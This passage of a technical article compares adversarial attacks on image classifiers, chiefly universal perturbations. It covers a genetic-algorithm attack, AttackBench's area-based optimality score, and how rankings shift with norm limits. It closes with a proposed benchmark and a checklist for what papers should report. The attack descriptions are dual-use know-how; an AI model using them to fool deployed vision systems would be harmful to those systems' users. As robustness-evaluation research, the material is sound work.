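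The attack is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting and recombining the better ones. It keeps 50 candidates, whose values mostly start at zero. In each generation, it draws small random groups of candidates and picks the fittest of each group as parents. A new candidate takes each value from one of its two parents at random. The algorithm then replaces 0.5% of the values in some candidates with new random ones, and sets more values to zero in candidates still above the norm limit.

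The limit falls from 85 to 35 over 64 generations, by the same percentage each generation, so it is about 55 halfway through. This lets the search try large perturbations early on. Wang and colleagues at first carried the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, but a large perturbation from the first generation then remained the best candidate for the rest of the run. They removed this rule so that smaller perturbations could replace it.

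The norm fell from about 110 to about 40, still slightly above the limit. These figures appear to be for standardised pixels. On that scale, a norm of 40 corresponds to a mean squared change of about 36 on the 0–255 scale, which fits the reported average of less than 50. The l2-norm on the 0–255 scale would be about 2,300, close to the limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for ImageNet in 2016.

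Wang and colleagues compare their attack with EUPA, the 2024 evolutionary attack it builds on:

| | EUPA (2024) | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet's accuracy after the attack | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| Mean squared change | 393.59 | below 50 |
| Generations | 1,408 | 64 |

The newer attack beats EUPA on all three of these metrics. Going by the figures, the l2-norm of its perturbation is at most 36% of EUPA's. The number of generations is a fair measure of computation only if both attacks test similar numbers of candidates and images per generation. The newer attack's perturbation, computed on GoogLeNet, also lowered the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%.

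The paper does not give λ, so nobody can reproduce its trade-off between success and perturbation size. It also omits the running time and the number of queries. If the algorithm tests each of its 50 candidates once per generation on a batch of 64 images, it uses about 205,000 queries, compared with D-BADGE's 80 million. Wang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether EUPA worked better with a fixed limit on size or with size as a second objective.

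### Comparing whole curves

Another way to combine success and norm is to measure the area under a curve, which takes in every norm limit up to a chosen maximum. Cinà and colleagues do this for image-specific attacks in AttackBench. For each image, the benchmark records the norm of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds. Images that the model already misclassifies count as zero. The robust accuracy ρ(ξ) is the share of images for which this smallest norm exceeds ξ, and the area under the robustness evaluation curve is

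AUREC = ∫ ρ(ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0 to ξ₀

A stronger attack has a smaller area, because it lowers the model's accuracy with smaller perturbations. To find out how small the area could be, Cinà and colleagues build a reference from all the attacks they tested, taking the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. The upper end ξ₀ is the norm at which the reference has fooled the model on every image. An attack's optimality is

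optimality = (ρ(0) · ξ₀ − AUREC of the attack) / (ρ(0) · ξ₀ − AUREC of the reference)

Here ρ(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ρ(0) · ξ₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. Optimality is therefore 0% for such an attack and 100% for one that matches the reference on every image.

Suppose two attacks find perturbations with these norms for four images, all of which the model first labels correctly:

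| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The reference fools the model on all four images at a norm of 4, so ξ₀ is 4. The area is the average of the four norms, with any norm above 4 counted as 4. This gives 2.75 for A, 3 for B and 2.5 for the reference. A's optimality is (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5), or 83%, and B's is 67%.

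The ranking at a single norm limit depends on the limit chosen. B succeeds on more images at limits of 2 and 4, and A succeeds on more at 3. A needs a norm of 6 on the fourth image, but this does not worsen its index, because the hardest image counts as ξ₀ for every attack. With thousands of test images, the effect of one image is negligible.

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient, so an attack that uses one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts the passes itself and stops any attack that exceeds the cap. It keeps the best perturbation found, whereas many attack programs return the last one. If an attack is designed for a fixed norm limit, the benchmark searches for the lowest limit at which the attack succeeds.

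Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. They ran them against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks. An attack's final score for each dataset is its average optimality over that dataset's models.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 with the l1-norm, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. By default, ART's version starts from five random points instead of the original's one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. With no limit on the norm, the two versions had almost the same success rate, 100% and 98.8%.

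An attack's original code sometimes performs worse than another implementation. On ImageNet with the l∞-norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. AdvLib's version optimises a different loss function by default. A paper that compares its new attack with APGD should therefore name the implementation and its settings, so that readers can tell how strong the baseline was.

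Optimality combines success and norm but leaves out computation, which AttackBench reports separately. On CIFAR-10 with the l1-norm, PDPGD reached an optimality of 93.2% in 280 seconds, compared with 90.9% in 892 seconds for APGD. PDPGD was not better on every metric, however, because it used 1,990 passes per image and APGD used 1,530.

### Query tiers and crossing curves

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this approach to combinations of attacks with a fixed total number of passes per image. They offer three tiers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. The procedure starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly gives more to the attack that adds the most optimality per extra pass. Each tier extends the one below, so a user can start with the smallest and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

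They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. Under l2 limits, average optimality on the 13 models rose from 98.83% with 4,000 passes to 99.56% with 12,000. Tripling the computation therefore added only 0.73 percentage points, which readers couldn't see if a benchmark published only the result with 12,000 passes.

The ranking of attacks can depend on whether the comparison uses one norm limit or the whole curve. With 12,000 passes under the l∞-norm, the combinations matched or exceeded the optimality of AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. At the single limit that researchers usually report, they matched or exceeded AutoAttack on only five.

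The same is true when researchers rank defended models. At the usual l2 limit of 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1, one CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 71.1% under AutoAttack and another kept 58.9%. Their accuracy curves crossed at larger limits, and the second model scored slightly higher on an area-based index of robustness, 60.4% against 59.5%. Under l2 limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places as the l∞ limit changed.

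With an index based on area, users don't have to pick one limit, but they still have to pick a norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under l∞ came 16th of 20 under l2. A single area can also hide where a curve is high or low. Someone who cares only about barely visible perturbations would learn more from the left end of the curve than from its total area.

### Why universal attacks need a different benchmark

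An image-specific attack can produce a curve of success rate against norm limit from one run. The run finds the smallest successful norm for each image, and the success rate at each limit is the share of images whose norm falls below it. A universal perturbation has no separate norm for each image, because the same pattern must work on all of them. Rescaling one perturbation is not enough, so the attack has to compute a new one for every limit, and the researcher has to measure each on the whole test set.

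AttackBench's reference would also be misleading for universal attacks. Suppose one universal perturbation fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Taking the better result for each image gives a success rate of 100%, although neither perturbation exceeds 50%. The reference would then represent an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image. A fairer reference is the highest success rate that any attack reaches with one perturbation at a given norm limit.

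A benchmark for universal attacks would also have to fix the upper end of the curve in advance by setting a maximum norm. AttackBench extends the area to the norm at which robust accuracy reaches zero, but universal attacks on CIFAR-10 tend to level off near a success rate of 90%.

Image-specific and universal attacks also differ in how extra computation affects their results. An image-specific attack can save the smallest successful perturbation found so far for each image, so more passes never make its result worse. The number of images a universal attack fools can vary from batch to batch, so to save its best perturbation, it would have to test candidates on a separate set of images, and those tests would count towards its queries.

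### What a universal benchmark would measure and cost

The natural adaptation is to measure success as a function of both the norm limit ξ and the query budget Q:

S(ξ, Q) = average over runs of #{k(x + v) ≠ k(x)} / N

In each run, the attack uses at most Q queries to compute a new perturbation v with a norm of at most ξ. The N test images are images the attack has not used. For white-box attacks, the budget Q would count forward and backward passes, as in AttackBench.

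The results form a grid, with one success rate for each combination of limit and budget. Readers can check whether one attack has the highest success rate throughout or only with many queries or large perturbations. Averages over the grid are useful summaries, but they depend on the range of limits and budgets it covers. For example, D-BADGE's average success rate on VGG19 is about 65% for l∞ limits from 7 to 13, but only 54% for limits from 7 to 10.

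Such a grid is expensive because each norm limit needs a separate computation. The table below uses the times from the D-BADGE study to estimate the cost of testing each universal attack at five limits with five runs each, on one graphics card:

| Attack | One run on each of the five networks | Five limits, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| D-BADGE | 11 hours | 12 days |
| DUAttack | 42 hours | 44 days |
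| DF-UAP | 249 hours | 259 days |

These estimates assume that the norm limit does not affect the time, which is doubtful for DF-UAP because of its stopping rule. The experiments could also run on many cards at once. On ResNet18 alone, D-BADGE's 25 runs would take less than two days and use about 2 billion queries. Those queries would cost about $3 million on a commercial service charging $1.50 per thousand, so such a benchmark would need local models.

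Testing D-BADGE accurately at several query budgets requires a separate run for each, because it adjusts its step size on a schedule that spans the whole run. A perturbation saved halfway through would differ from the one produced by a run with half the budget. Separate runs with a half and a quarter of the queries would add 75% to the running time, but smaller batches would save more time than that. With 64 images per batch, 25 runs on ResNet18 would take about 29 hours.

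No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare universal attacks on several metrics at once, although several papers cover part of this comparison. *LAMP* (2026) presents a universal attack on models that process several images together with text, and plots its success against the norm limit. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) varies both the norm limit and the number of queries, but its attack, DPAttack, is image-specific. DPAttack generally beats ADBA, but needs slightly more queries on average at the smallest norm limit when many queries are allowed.

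*TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark for black-box attacks that use several substitute models, covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In its tests, refining the perturbation with queries to the victim model brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims. This shows why it is useful to retest attacks under the same conditions, but the benchmark does not seem to include universal perturbations.

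The closest precedent is a 2023 study by Weng and colleagues, who compared loss functions for universal attacks using the same training procedure for each. They found that a simple loss, which makes the scores for the original and perturbed images as dissimilar as possible, had the highest overall success rate in untargeted attacks. They tested only an l∞ limit of 10, so this ranking may not hold at other limits.

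### What a paper should report

Until such a benchmark exists, readers depend on what each paper discloses. For example, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* states that it omitted the rival attack AT-UAP from one comparison because that attack's code was not public, so readers know that comparison is incomplete.

To let others check a comparison of universal attacks, a paper should report:

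- **Success:** the exact definition, the test images, the model's accuracy without an attack and the success rate of random noise of the same size.
- **Size:** the norm limit, the pixel scale, and the l2- and l∞-norms of the final perturbation, with success rates at several limits.
- **Computation:** the attacker's access to the model, the number of updates, the batch size and the total number of queries or of forward and backward passes.
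- **Time:** the elapsed time, the hardware, the stopping rule and whether the time includes evaluation.
- **Variation:** the number of runs, the mean and standard deviation, and the predicted label for every test image.
- **Competing attacks:** the source of each implementation or copied result, the settings, including any penalty weight, and the effort spent on tuning.
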